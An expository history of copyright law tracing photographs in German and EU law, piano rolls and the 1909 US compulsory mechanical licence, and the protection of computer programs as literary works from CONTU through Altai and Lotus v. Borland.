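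In 1907 German legislators moved photographs into the same statute as the visual arts, which made the photographer an author, but they kept a separate, shorter term for photographs. The Copyright Act of 1965 then divided photographs into two classes. Photographic works (*Lichtbildwerke*) are personal intellectual creations and have copyright. Ordinary photographs (*Lichtbilder*) have a related right under section 72, which belongs to the person who took the picture.

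| German law of | Photographic works | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1876 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1907 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 1940 | 25 years | 25 years |
| 1965 | 25 years | 25 years |
| 1985 | Life plus 70 years | 25 years, or 50 for documents of contemporary history |
| 1995 | Life plus 70 years | 50 years |

The flat terms run from publication, with separate rules for unpublished pictures. Until 1965 the law had only one class of photograph, so the figure is the same in both columns.

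The table shows that the two levels of protection made little practical difference for their first twenty years. In 1965 the government thought judges would find it almost impossible to separate artistic photographs from ordinary ones, so it gave both the same term and nearly the same rights. The distinction began to matter in 1985, when photographic works gained the same term as paintings. Legislators also extended the right in photographs that documented contemporary history, which gave judges another hard question to decide. Ten years later they dropped this category and gave every ordinary photograph fifty years of protection.

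German courts require only a minimum of personal intellectual effort for protection under Section 72, which nearly any snapshot meets but a mere photocopy does not. The right is also narrow in practice, because it covers the photograph itself and not the way its subject is arranged. Someone else may go to the same place and take a similar picture. Austria and Spain have comparable rights, lasting 50 and 25 years respectively, and Ukraine has since enacted a separate 25-year right in AI outputs.

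### A portrait of a kidnapped child

The 1993 European directive on copyright terms required member states to give full copyright to any photograph that was its author's own intellectual creation, regardless of merit or purpose. German courts had previously expected a photographic work to stand out from ordinary professional pictures, so they had to lower that bar.

*Painer* (2011) tested how low the originality threshold was. Eva-Maria Painer, an Austrian freelance photographer, had taken portraits of Natascha Kampusch as a young girl, before Kampusch was abducted in 1998. When Kampusch escaped in 2006, newspapers had no current picture of her, so they printed Painer's portraits and a computer-made image that aged one of them to suggest how she might look. Painer sued the publishers. The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, among other things, whether portrait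 photographs deserve weaker copyright because they leave the photographer so little room for creativity.

In *Painer*, the EU Court of Justice held that copyright in a portrait photograph is no weaker than in any other work if the photographer's free and creative choices give the picture a "personal touch". The photographer can choose the background, pose and lighting beforehand, the framing and angle during the shot, and the print and its development afterwards. The national court still had to decide whether Painer's pictures met the test.

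After the ruling, many routine studio portraits could qualify for full copyright, so fewer pictures depended on the weaker right. That right still covers pictures whose makers cannot show such choices, and claimants can use it without arguing about those choices.

### Museums and old paintings

The lower right caused the most trouble when the subject of the photograph was itself a picture. In 2018 the German Federal Court of Justice ruled for the Reiss-Engelhorn Museums in Mannheim against a volunteer who had uploaded the museum's photographs of artworks whose copyrights had expired to Wikimedia Commons, the free media library used by Wikipedia. The court held that the photographer's decisions about position, distance, angle and exposure involved enough personal effort to satisfy section 72. Bridgeman had lost in New York over very similar pictures because American law has no such lower right.

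In practice, a museum could photograph a centuries-old painting and control the picture for another fifty years. A rival photographer could in theory take a new one, but would have to get into the building with a camera. The Mannheim museum banned visitors from taking photographs, and the same court enforced the ban against the volunteer's own pictures as a term of the visitor's contract.

Article 14 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive changed the rule. Once the copyright in a work of visual art has expired, a reproduction of it gets neither copyright nor a related right unless the reproduction is its author's own intellectual creation. A photographer who lights a statue in an unusual way can still have copyright in the picture. The article does not require a museum to admit photographers or hand over its files. Germany enacted the rule in 2021. Britain had left the EU and did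 not adopt Article 14, though its courts now apply the same test of originality.

### What the second level bought

The clearest advantage of the German system was that judges could protect press and product photographs without having to find that each one expressed a personality. American judges had no such option, and they broadened authorship until it covered nearly every photograph. German judges kept the standard for full copyright fairly high until European law intervened. The weaker right also made cases simpler, since a claimant mainly had to prove who took the picture and when.

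The system only postponed the question of originality. While the shorter term runs, the parties seldom need to know which class a photograph belongs to. Once fifty years have passed, a news picture from the 1960s may be free to use or protected until seventy years after the photographer's death, depending on whether it counts as original, a judgement that the government of 1965 had thought unworkable. People who want to use old photographs bear that uncertainty.

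The right under section 72 arises automatically, even in pictures nobody made for sale. Sellers who use a stranger's snapshot in an online auction can receive a lawyer's letter demanding payment, and arguing that the picture is banal will not help them. Section 72 has probably not led to many more photographs, since amateurs take them anyway and professionals in countries without such a right kept working. Palmer made a stronger case for protection in 1862, when he argued that some photographers spend heavily to get a picture that others can copy cheaply. His argument supports a right for a photographer who travelled to the Crimea better than it supports one for every snapshot.

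## Piano rolls and the compulsory licence

Composers, unlike photographers, did not have to persuade judges that they were authors. But in the 1880s manufacturers found a way to sell composers' songs as rolls of punched paper that a machine could play, and judges had to decide whether such a roll was a copy of the song.

### How a roll plays a piano

The paper in a player piano passes over a bar with a row of small ducts, each connected to the mechanism for one note. Solid paper seals a duct. When a hole passes over the duct, air rushes in and drives a pneumatic device that sounds the note. The hole's position across the paper determines which note plays, and its length determines how long the note lasts. An operator still controlled speed and expression on the early instruments, and the quality of the performance depended largely on the operator's skill.

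Justice William Day described three ways of making a roll in the U.S. Supreme Court's *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908). In the first, an arranger worked from the printed score and marked on paper where each hole should go. A second worker cut the holes, and the factory used the corrected sheet as a stencil for a master, from which a machine punched the rolls for sale. Workers added expression marks with rubber stamps. The other two ways were to copy a rival's roll or to have a pianist play an instrument that recorded the notes as holes.

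In 1902 Americans had 70,000 to 75,000 instruments in use that played piano rolls, and manufacturers made 1 to 1.5 million rolls. Composers and publishers earned their money from sheet music, and most roll makers paid them nothing. At congressional hearings in 1906, the composers John Philip Sousa and Victor Herbert complained that roll and phonograph record makers were taking "part of their brain and genius" for free. Harry Henn, a law professor at Cornell, reports this in a study printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960).

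Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* uses old case files to show that at least one manufacturer, the Automatic Music Paper Company, paid for a song. It gave the songwriter Harry Kennedy a licence fee in 1882 for "Cradle's Empty, Baby's Gone". When the inventor John McTammany put the same song on a roll, Kennedy and the company sued him together. They lost in 1888. Judge Colt, of the federal court in Massachusetts, was not convinced that the perforated sheets were copies of sheet music, because they were not made to be read and formed part of a machine. The Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in 1892 because nobody had printed the record of the case.

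### The Berne protocol and Boosey v Whight

European governments had by then taken the manufacturers' side. In 1886 ten countries signed the Berne Convention, the first general treaty on copyright, with a protocol that allowed the making and selling of instruments that mechanically reproduce tunes from the "private domain", meaning music still in copyright. The protocol did not distinguish between musical boxes, which have their tunes built in, and piano rolls sold separately, though its wording suits musical boxes better. The House committee of 1909 found that several countries' own laws gave manufacturers the same freedom.

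The English publisher Boosey tested the point by suing Whight, a seller of rolls, over three songs. Boosey lost at trial in 1899 and again in the Court of Appeal. Lindley, who presided over the appeal, accepted that Whight had in one sense copied the sheet music, but held that Boosey's right covered the bars, notes and printed signs on the page, not the sounds or any mechanism for producing them. He thought a perforated sheet might infringe if people read it to sing or play, but held that a roll that worked inside the instrument did not.

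The 1899 ruling held that the tempo and loudness markings on Whight's rolls, copied from the score to guide the operator, did infringe. A manufacturer could therefore copy the whole melody and harmony but not these markings. Cronin, in a commentary on the case, calls this paradoxical and thinks the reasoning tortured. The ruling is at least consistent, because the markings were read by a person and the holes were not.

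In 1901 an American appeals court in Washington applied the same reasoning to sound recordings. Music publishers had sued George Rosey for selling wax cylinders of two of their popular songs. The court wrote that even an expert musician could not read the marks in the wax, and compared the cylinders to the metal ones in old musical boxes, which no one had regarded as infringing.

### "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe"

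The White-Smith Music Publishing Company owned the copyrights in two songs by Adam Geibel, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe". The Apollo Company sold player pianos and rolls for both songs. White-Smith asked the federal courts in New York to stop the sales, lost twice, and argued its case before the Supreme Court in January 1908.

White-Smith's lawyers said that a composer's property is the order of the notes, just as a novelist's is the order of the words. Apollo's own witnesses admitted copying that order. White-Smith's lawyers also argued that Congress had never required that copies be readable without equipment, so it made no difference what equipment the reader used. Apollo's lawyers replied that Congress had protected particular objects, such as printed sheets, and that if new machines called for a wider right, Congress would have to grant it.

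The Court ruled for Apollo on February 24. Day adopted one expert's definition of a copy of a musical composition, "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". The copyright statute fitted this definition because it required composers to deposit copies with the Librarian of Congress and infringers to give up every "sheet". Most of the witnesses agreed that even people who made rolls for a living could not read them as music. Day concluded that a roll was part of a machine, not a copy. He added that White-Smith's reading would also make every musical box and phonograph record an infringement, which he did not believe Congress had intended.

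Day gave two further reasons that had little to do with machines. Congress had amended the copyright statute several times since the 1888 decision without mentioning rolls, and he took this as a sign that it agreed with the decision. He also pointed to an 1891 law that gave copyright to foreigners whose countries treated Americans equally. If rolls infringed in the United States, German and French composers could have sued American manufacturers, but the Berne protocol would have prevented American composers from suing in Germany or France.

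White-Smith's lawyers had cited the Oscar Wilde case, in which the Court read the word "writings" broadly enough to cover photographs. In White-Smith, the Court read "copy" much more narrowly. Congress had already put photographs in the statute, so in 1884 the Court only had to uphold it, whereas in 1908 the Court would have had to extend the statute itself, against every earlier ruling and at the expense of an industry that had grown up relying on those rulings. Day acknowledged that manufacturers were using music without paying for it, and said that composers should take that complaint to Congress.

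Justice Holmes disliked the outcome but concurred because so many courts at home and abroad had already reached it. He described a musical composition as an arrangement of sounds, fixed in a form from which it can be reproduced "with or without continuous human intervention", and thought copyright should cover every way of reproducing what gives the composition its worth. In principle, he wrote, anything that mechanically reproduced the sounds ought to count as a copy, and if the statute was too narrow, Congress should change it unless some outside policy consideration weighed against doing so. Congress soon found such a consideration in the risk that the Aeolian Company would monopolise piano rolls.

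### Aeolian's contracts

Aeolian, the successor of the firm that had paid Harry Kennedy in 1882, sold the Pianola, the best-known player piano. In 1902 it began signing contracts with music publishers for the exclusive right to put their songs on rolls. No such right existed yet, so the contracts depended on a court recognising one. Aeolian promised to pay for the lawsuit, which was *White-Smith*, and had spent $50,000 on it by 1906.

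According to the House Committee on Patents' *The House Report 1 on the Copyright Act of 1909* (1909), Aeolian signed more than 80 leading publishers to contracts covering all the copyrighted music they owned or might later acquire. The contracts ran for decades, and Aeolian could extend them almost indefinitely. It later prepared a second set that would take effect if Congress, rather than the Court, created the right. If composers had won by either route, Aeolian's competitors could not have used the songs under contract.

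A contributor to Mechanical Music Digest, a mailing list for enthusiasts, identifies the defendant in the English case as Aeolian's British dealer. If that is right, the dealer argued in London that anyone was free to make rolls, a few years before Aeolian paid lawyers in New York to argue the opposite.

Congress had begun a general revision of copyright in 1905, and early drafts gave composers full control over mechanical reproduction. At the hearings John O'Connell, speaking for several New York manufacturers of player pianos, said that this would give one company a monopoly of the roll business. He said his clients would accept paying composers if any manufacturer that paid could use the music. The Senate committee still favoured the composers' bill, the House committee opposed it, and both then waited for the Supreme Court to rule.

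After the ruling, Senator Reed Smoot asked the interested groups to agree on a text. Songwriters, piano manufacturers and record companies accepted a universal royalty of two cents, though the record companies thought this was too high for cheap records. Some music publishers objected, and Congress adjourned in 1908 without a bill. Publishers with Aeolian contracts had reason to object, since an exclusive right is worth much less once anybody can record the song for two cents.

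Members of Congress proposed several royalty schemes. One bill set the royalty at the lowest rate the copyright owner had agreed with any licensee. Another required a stamp, bought from the owner, on every roll and record, with three months to a year in prison for forging one. Others proposed a tenth of the retail price, or a twentieth of what the manufacturer received. Representative Frank Currier's bill of February 1909 settled on a flat two cents, which people at the time considered equal to about five percent of the manufacturer's price, implying a price of about 40 cents. The House passed it, the Senate rushed it through a night session on March 3, and President Theodore Roosevelt signed it the next day.

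The House committee wrote that it had first meant to give composers full control over the new right. It concluded from the hearings that this would probably create a "mechanical-music trust", in which one company bought up the popular songs and so controlled the market for the machines. The committee wrote that Congress grants copyright "primarily for the benefit of the public". Its members believed they were still doing more for composers than any other legislature had. Italy was the only country they knew of where a manufacturer of records needed the composer's consent, and that rule came from a court decision still under appeal.

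It is hard to tell how serious the danger was. Nathan Burkan, who had filed a brief for Victor Herbert in the Supreme Court, wrote a pamphlet at Aeolian's request denying that the company had signed up all popular music. White-Smith's treasurer, Walter Bacon, said that competitors had greatly exaggerated the threat, and regretted that Aeolian never came to the hearings to answer them. Both men were on the side that stood to gain, but the competitors also had an interest in raising the alarm. Mostly IP History infers from Burkan's pamphlet that Aeolian expected at least a dominant position in player pianos. The inference is reasonable given the 80 publishers, and about ten years later the Federal Trade Commission ordered the company to stop practices that included price-fixing.

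Fear of an Aeolian monopoly does not justify everything Congress did. The licence covered phonograph records as well as rolls, but by Burkan's account Aeolian's contracts did not cover records. The record companies said they also feared a monopoly, and they received the same cheap access to songs as the roll makers.

### Two cents a roll

Section 1(e) of the 1909 Act gave the owner of a musical copyright the exclusive right to record the music in any form from which it could be "read or reproduced". An owner could keep a song off rolls and records, but once the owner had made, permitted or knowingly tolerated a recording, any manufacturer could record the same song for two cents a copy. This was the first compulsory licence in federal copyright law, though in the 1780s four states had passed copyright statutes that let others publish a book when its owner failed to supply it in reasonable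 numbers at a reasonable price.

An owner who used the right had to file a notice at the Copyright Office, and otherwise could not win an infringement suit. A manufacturer relying on the licence had to notify the owner by registered mail. The owner could then require the manufacturer to report under oath, on the 20th of each month, the copies it had made during the previous month. Royalties on those copies were due the same day.

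A manufacturer that made and sold 10,000 rolls of a new song owed the copyright owner 10,000 × $0.02, or $200. The wording reproduced by govinfo sets the royalty on each part "manufactured", so a firm that made 12,000 rolls and sold 10,000 owed $240. If the first manufacturer ignored a written demand for the $200, a judge could raise the award to $600 on the likelier reading of the statute. The copyright owner was often a publisher, and the composer's share depended on the contract between them.

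These sums were modest, but some titles sold many more copies. In April 1908 Aeolian listed its best-selling rolls, each of which had sold more than 25,000 copies. At two cents a copy, 25,000 copies would have earned $500 in royalties. Composers believed that the record companies had sold 100,000 or more records of songs such as "Love Me and the World Is Mine", which would have earned at least $2,000.

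The owners of those songs received nothing, because Congress limited the right to music published and copyrighted after July 1, 1909. Geibel's two songs from 1897 remained free for any roll maker to use. A federal appeals court confirmed in 1955 that the right did not cover a song first copyrighted before the cut-off, even if its copyright was later renewed.

Henn observes that Congress changed the result of *White-Smith* but not its reasoning. Manufacturers now had to pay royalties on rolls, but the new statute did not classify a roll as a copy. The Court's definition of a copy survived until the revision of 1976, and a federal judge in Chicago still relied on it in *Data Cash* (1979), a dispute over a computer program stored in a chip. The question of whether an object that only a machine can read is a copy of a work returned in 2025, when a Munich court in *GEMA v OpenAI* and a London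 court in *Getty v Stability* answered it differently for AI models.

### Europe changes its mind

The Berne union revised its treaty at Berlin in 1908, a few months after the American ruling, and reversed the protocol of 1886. The new Article 13 gave authors of musical works the exclusive right to authorise mechanical reproduction, though not retroactively. Each country could attach its own conditions, which had effect only within that country, so governments could recognise the right and introduce a compulsory licence at the same time.

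Britain did so after some argument. The Talking Machine World (1910), a record trade paper, set out the view of those who wanted composers to be free to license one manufacturer, several or none. They argued that this would not be a new right in Britain, because *Boosey v Whight* had never gone to the House of Lords and might have been wrongly decided.

In 1911 Parliament adopted a compulsory licence that, as in the United States, became available once the copyright owner had allowed a first recording. The royalty was five percent of the retail price, after an introductory period at half that rate, with a minimum of a halfpenny for each piece of music. It therefore rose with prices, whereas the American royalty was still two cents when Henn wrote in 1956. British officials also adopted the stamps that Congress had rejected, requiring record makers to buy adhesive labels from the copyright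 owner. In the Court of Appeal's *Boosey and Company, Limited v. Goodson Gramophone Record Company, Limited* (1930), the parties disputed who had to show that the labels would not stick.

The same statute also protected the rolls and records themselves, as if they were musical works, for fifty years from the making of the original plate. It treated whoever owned the plate when it was made as the author, even if the owner was a company. The Act had the same rule for photographs. If Parliament had based authorship on creative choices, the singer, the band or the engineer might have qualified, and the company that paid for the session would have been a weak candidate.

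### Copying a rival's record

American record companies also asked Congress for copyright in their recordings before the 1909 Act, but did not get it. The compulsory licence covered only the song. A pirate could pay two cents for the composition and press copies of another company's recording of it, and the company that had paid the musicians had no federal copyright in the recording.

Aeolian found a partial remedy when the Royal Music Roll Company duplicated its rolls. It sued as the licensee of the songs. Judge John Hazel of the federal court in Buffalo held, in a decision reprinted by Mechanical Music Digest, that the compulsory licence allowed a manufacturer to make its own roll from the sheet music, but not to copy a competitor's. The ruling protected the labour in a roll only through the copyright in the music, so it did not help with old songs, whose owners had no mechanical right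 to license.

Before 1972, record companies in the United States relied mostly on state law to stop unauthorized copying. California made record piracy a crime, and in *Goldstein v. California* (1973) the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of people who had copied commercial recordings onto tape. Cheap tape copying had made piracy a serious problem, and in 1971 Congress amended the law to give federal copyright to sound recordings made on or after February 15, 1972. Britain had protected records for sixty years by then.

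### The licence today

Player pianos went out of fashion in the late 1920s, when electrical recording and radio replaced them, but the licence remains. Anyone in the United States can still record a version of a published song without permission once its owner has released a recording of it. Three Copyright Royalty Judges now set the rates, and one of them must have significant knowledge of economics, according to the Copyright Royalty Board's *Recent Announcements* (2026).

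For discs and permanent downloads, the judges start from 12 cents a song and adjust the rate each year for consumer prices. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Cost of Living Adjustment to Royalty Rates and Terms* (2025) set the 2026 rate at 13.1 cents a song or 2.52 cents a minute, whichever is greater. For 2027 it will be 13.6 cents or 2.62 cents a minute, whichever is greater, according to Newsroom America's *US Copyright Royalty Judges Announce 3.9% Cost-of-Living Increase* (2026). The royalty on 10,000 copies will then be $1,360 for a three-minute song and $1,572 for a six-minute song, or 15.72 cents a copy for the longer song.

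The songwriter's payment has nonetheless shrunk in real terms. Mostly IP History equates the $50,000 that Aeolian spent on lawyers with more than $1.2 million in 2018. At that ratio, the original two-cent royalty would be worth at least 48 cents, more than three times the 2027 rate.

Streaming services pay separate rates under the same licence. Music Business Worldwide's *Here’s exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Spotify, Apple, Amazon, Pandora and Google filed their rate proposals for 2028 to 2032.

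## Computer programs as literary works

Composers lost in 1908 partly because no one could read a piano roll. Programmers later met a similar objection. They write source code that other programmers can read, in a language such as FORTRAN. A program called a compiler then translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer acts on. A manufacturer can store the object code as a pattern of connections in a chip, where the text becomes a working part of a machine.

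A piano roll produces music that people hear, but many programs only do things like time traffic lights or control a car's exhaust. The American Copyright Act of 1976 supports arguments both for and against copyright in programs. Its definition of literary works covers works expressed in "words, numbers, or other verbal or numerical symbols", which describes a program well. But the Act also bars copyright in processes, and a program exists to carry out a process.

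### The first registrations

The U.S. Copyright Office began to register computer programs in 1964, before any judge had ruled on them. In a letter of May 19 that year, the Register of Copyrights, who heads the agency, doubted whether a program was the "writing" of an author in the Constitution's sense. The agency gave applicants the benefit of the doubt, as was its practice, and accepted programs if applicants deposited a version that people could read.

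Few companies applied to register programs. The Copyright Office had registered 1,205 by January 1, 1977, and 971 of them came from two computer manufacturers, IBM and Burroughs, according to the final report of the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU). Congress had created CONTU at the end of 1974 to advise on computers and photocopying. One of its members, the novelist John Hersey, quoted an estimate that Americans were writing about a million programs a year. His *Dissent of Commissioner Hersey* concluded that companies preferred secrecy and had registered a few programs as a precaution.

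The figures may also reflect how companies sold software. Until 1969, IBM supplied its machines and programs together, and early programs often ran on only one model, so a rival had little use for a copy.

### CONTU's recommendation

According to CONTU's *The Commission and Its Recommendations*, a majority of the commissioners recommended in July 1978 that Congress state explicitly that programs could be copyrighted. They also wanted Congress to allow anyone who lawfully held a program to copy or adapt it for their own use, and to repeal section 117 of the 1976 statute, which had frozen the old law for computer uses until the commission reported. They thought no amendment was needed for works that people create with computers.

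The majority's main reason in CONTU's *Computer Programs* was economic. They compared the earliest computers, whose instructions were part of the wiring, to a nineteenth-century music box. The box's ridged brass wheel needed no legal protection, because copying it meant paying to make another wheel. But a reel of magnetic tape costs little to copy, whether it holds a Chopin étude or a program.

The commissioners thought that people would distribute a program only if the first buyer paid its whole cost, the seller could spread the cost over many protected copies, a government or foundation paid, or the writer did not care about money. Charging the first buyer the whole cost would make programs very expensive, and the last two cases were rare outside universities and government projects. A seller can recover the cost of a $100,000 program by charging $100 a copy if a thousand people buy it,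 but not if a competitor can copy the first one sold. The majority also pointed to the record piracy that the piano-roll ruling had allowed.

The commissioners rejected the argument that a program is a machine part. CONTU's *Scope of Copyright in Programs* compares a program to a videotape, which is not part of the projector. Anyone may make a computer do the same job as a copyrighted program, but they must write their own instructions. The commissioners counted a program on tape or in a computer's memory as a copy because someone could print it out. They thought copyright stopped only where the instructions pass through the processor as electrical impulses.

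The argument depended on there being more than one way to write a program. Dan McCracken, vice-president of the Association for Computing Machinery, told the commission that there were infinitely many ways in principle and dozens or hundreds in practice. When a commissioner compared this to the number of ways of writing *Hamlet*, McCracken agreed. The majority said that if only one set of instructions would do a job, others could copy it without infringing. They did not draw a general line between a program and the process it carries out, and left that to federal judges.

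Melville Nimmer, the commission's vice-chairman and a leading copyright scholar, suggested protecting only programs used to produce copyrighted output. The majority objected that this would protect a text editor but not a program that monitors patients in intensive care.

### The cam

Hersey agreed that programmers deserved legal protection, and he accepted copyright in their flow charts and written drafts. He objected to copyright in the version that runs the machine, which he called "a machine-control element". He compared it to a cam, a shaped piece of metal that makes a drill advance, pause, pull back to clear the chips and go on more slowly. An engineer may write out that sequence in words before the cam performs it, but nobody calls a cam a literary work. In his view, records and films were different because they deliver the author's expression to a human ear or eye.

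Hersey also argued that the evidence did not show a need for copyright protection. CONTU had not received one case of program copying that other laws could not deal with, and a Stanford Research Institute study of 168 computer crimes contained none either. A survey that CONTU had paid for, mostly of smaller firms, described copyright protection for software as "of monumental insignificance to the industry". The trade associations that pressed hardest for protection represented large corporations, and Hersey warned that these companies would use every right they could get to tie their programs to their own machines.

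CONTU's majority argued in *Economic Effects of Program Copyright* that software firms were easy to start, noting that one with more than $100 million in annual sales had reportedly begun with less than $1,000. The majority added that the government could use antitrust law if a computer manufacturer abused its position.

Hersey described the chip accurately, but his proposal would have removed protection where copying was becoming easy. Someone who duplicates a chip takes every instruction the programmer wrote and can convert them back into a form people can read. Hersey's argument about the lack of evidence was stronger, but in June 1978, a month before CONTU reported, a Florida company learned of a rival chess computer that turned out to run the Florida company's program.

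### The chess computer

Data Cash Systems hired a consultant to write a program that played chess at six levels of difficulty. It began selling the program in late 1977 in a hand-held computer called CompuChess. The program was stored in a read-only memory chip, where a connection in the silicon represented a 1 and a missing connection represented a 0. JS&A, an Illinois company, then released a chess computer with an identical chip. The same manufacturer had made both chips, using a punched paper tape supplied by a Hong Kong company to make the second.

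In *Data Cash Systems, Inc. v. JS&A Group, Inc.* (1979), Judge Flaum concluded that a chip holding a computer program was not a copy of the program, although both sides had assumed it was. Flaum had to apply the law as it stood at the end of 1977, because Congress had not yet repealed the section that froze it. That law still followed the piano-roll case, which defined a copy as something people can see and read. A printout of the source code met this definition, but Flaum called the chip "a mechanical tool or a machine part" and compared it to a finished building, which is not a copy of the architect's plans.

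Flaum added in a footnote that the 1976 statute would not have changed the result, even though its definition of a copy includes objects that people can read only with a machine. On that view, a competitor could duplicate any program sold in a chip. Data Cash lost its copyright claim but could still sue for unfair competition under state law.

Flaum's reasoning about the chip was a practical threat for less than a year. In *Data Cash Systems, Inc. v. JS&A Group, Inc.* (1980), the Seventh Circuit also ruled for JS&A, but because Data Cash had forfeited its rights under the old law by selling more than 2,500 machines in 1977 without a copyright notice. Neither side had defended Flaum's ruling on the chip, and the court did not consider it.

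### The 1980 amendment and Apple v. Franklin

Congress adopted CONTU's proposals almost word for word in December 1980. It defined a computer program as a set of instructions used "directly or indirectly in a computer" to bring about a certain result, repealed the section that had frozen the law on computer uses, and allowed users to make the copies they needed. The one significant change was to give that permission only to the "owner" of a copy, where CONTU had proposed giving it to any "rightful possessor". Software companies have since argued that customers who only license a program do not own their copy and so do not qualify.

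Judges concluded from the statutory definitions and the committee reports that a program is a literary work and a chip is a copy, though Congress had written neither. In *Tandy Corp. v. Personal Micro Computers, Inc.* (1981), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that a program imprinted on a silicon chip "falls easily" within the 1976 definition of a copy. An appeals court in Philadelphia took the same view in 1982, refusing to open an "unlimited loophole" that would let people duplicate a chip but not the program's text (quoted by Digital Law Online). Hollaar (2002), in *Copyright of Computer Programs*, credits the protection of software largely to "convenient timing and creative decisions".

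It was still unclear whether copyright protected operating systems, the programs that manage a computer and let other programs run on it. Franklin Computer sold a clone of the Apple II and had copied Apple's operating system. Franklin said it had to do so for its computer to run software written for the Apple. In 1982 the trial judge refused Apple an injunction and, in the ruling published by vLex, described an operating system as "in a sense a part of the machine".

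In August 1983 the Philadelphia appeals court reversed that ruling in *Apple v. Franklin* and held that copyright covers operating systems, programs in object code and programs stored in chips. To separate idea from expression, the court asked whether someone else could write a different program that performed the same function. If so, Apple's program was one of several possible ways to express the same idea. The judges treated Franklin's wish for compatibility as a commercial goal irrelevant to the question. Nussbaum (1984), in *Software Protection*, thought the decision had helped to stabilise the law.

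American law now treated a circuit in a car's emission control as a copy of a literary work. Hersey had invited his readers to ask any citizen in the street whether it was one.

### Separate rights for software and chips

In 1978 the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) published model provisions for a sui generis right in software as an alternative to copyright. Any country could enact them, but none did. Protection would have lasted 20 years from the first sale or commercial use and no more than 25 from creation. The owner could also have stopped others from running the program without permission, a power that copyright does not directly give. CONTU cited the WIPO work in support of its own position because the degree of protection was similar. Alistair Hirst, who attended the discussions for an international federation of authors' societies, wrote that no one there had made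 a convincing case that software needed additional protection.

Japan came closest to creating a separate right for software. In 1983 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry proposed a program right with a term of about 15 years, a registration system and compulsory licences in some circumstances. The ministry wanted Japanese companies to be able to build on existing software. American companies, which dominated the world market, saw the proposal as a short right that competitors could force them to share, and the US government objected strongly. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, which administered copyright, had its own bill and wanted to keep software under its authority. The trade ministry gave way, and in 1985 Japan added programs to its copyright statute but excluded programming languages, interface rules and algorithms.

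In the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984, Congress created a new right for the physical layout of a chip's circuit, called a mask work, but not for the program stored in it. The right lasts ten years, the owner must register within two years of first selling the chip, and competitors may take a chip apart to study it and use what they learn in an original design. These rules suited a product that becomes obsolete within a few years much better than the 75-year term that companies then received for programs.

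Copyright had a practical advantage over the other schemes because it already existed. A study for WIPO, quoted in CONTU's report, noted that several countries could protect programs under their current copyright laws. Members of the Berne Convention had to protect each other's authors without requiring registration. The United States did not join Berne until 1989, but the Universal Copyright Convention linked it to most of its trading partners. A new right would have needed new statutes and a new treaty, so an American company could get protection abroad sooner by persuading judges and officials that a program was a literary work.

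The chip law shows that a separate right could spread without a network of treaties if a country with a large enough market backed it. Congress offered protection to foreign chips only if their makers' governments protected American ones or were moving towards it, and Japan and the European Community soon passed similar laws. The United States used its trade power to get other countries to adopt a separate right for chips, and to block one for programs. American lobbying therefore explains the choice of copyright for programs at least as well as the treaties do.

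European legislators confirmed the choice in a 1991 directive that required member states to protect programs as literary works. Germany's highest civil court had held in 1985 that a program qualified for copyright only if it clearly surpassed the work of an average programmer, a test that most programs would fail. The directive required only that a program be its author's own intellectual creation. It also denied protection to the ideas underlying a program's interfaces and let programmers decompile a program (turn its object code back into something readable) when this was necessary to make another program work with it.

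The TRIPS agreement of 1994 extended the rule to every member of the World Trade Organization, and so to most of the world. Under Article 10, members must protect programs "whether in source or object code" as literary works under Berne. The minimum term is about fifty years, and members can bring a trade complaint against one that falls short. A member that now preferred Japan's 15-year term could not enact it in place of copyright.

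### How much of a program copyright covers

CONTU had expected most infringers to copy programs outright. The harder cases concerned programmers who wrote their own code but borrowed a program's structure, commands or interfaces. In 1986 an appeals court in Philadelphia gave owners broad protection in *Whelan v. Jaslow*, a case about software for dental laboratories. The court treated the efficient management of a dental laboratory as the program's only idea, and everything not necessary to that purpose as expression. A competitor who organised the same tasks in a similar way could then infringe without copying any code. Hersey had feared much the same result when he warned of covert protection for a program's underlying ideas.

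The federal appeals court in New York rejected that approach in *Altai*. Computer Associates sold a scheduling program for IBM mainframes with a component called ADAPTER, which let it work with different operating systems. Claude Arney, a programmer, left for a competitor, Altai, and took the ADAPTER source code with him. He copied about 30 percent of a new Altai component, OSCAR, from that code without anyone else at Altai knowing. When Computer Associates sued, Altai locked the stolen code away and had eight other programmers rewrite OSCAR, which took about six months. Altai accepted an award of $364,444 for the first version. The appeal was about the rewritten version, which had a similar structure but none of the copied code.

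Walker (1992), in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.*, set out a three-step test known as abstraction, filtration and comparison. A court breaks the older program down into levels, from individual instructions up to its general purpose. At each level it removes ideas, anything dictated by efficiency or by outside factors such as the hardware, and anything already in the public domain. It then compares what remains with the newer program.

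Filtering removes the most from well-engineered programs. If a programmer finds the most efficient way to sort a list of accounts, other competent programmers will probably find it too, so Walker treated that structure as inseparable from the idea. Filtering also removed the list of services that both programs requested, because the operating systems they had to work with determined it. Almost nothing of ADAPTER's structure remained, so Altai won.

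Computer Associates argued that companies would not invest in designing programs without broader protection. Walker replied that *Feist*, decided the year before, had ruled out copyright as a reward for effort. He expected the test to narrow protection, compared decisions in this field to fitting a square peg in a round hole, and suggested that Congress might need a second CONTU. Butler (1992) complained in *Pragmatism in Software Copyright* that the court had failed to establish a coherent doctrine. That criticism has some merit, since the levels of abstraction a judge chooses can determine what the test filters out. But courts elsewhere adopted the test, and *Whelan* lost most of its influence.

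*Lotus v. Borland* was a dispute over the menus of Lotus 1-2-3, the leading spreadsheet program of the 1980s. The program had 469 commands, such as "Copy" and "Print", arranged in more than 50 menus. Users also wrote macros, short stored sequences of those commands. Borland wrote its own code for its Quattro spreadsheets but copied Lotus's command words and their arrangement. According to the First Circuit's 1995 opinion, it did this so that Lotus users could switch without learning new commands or rewriting their macros.

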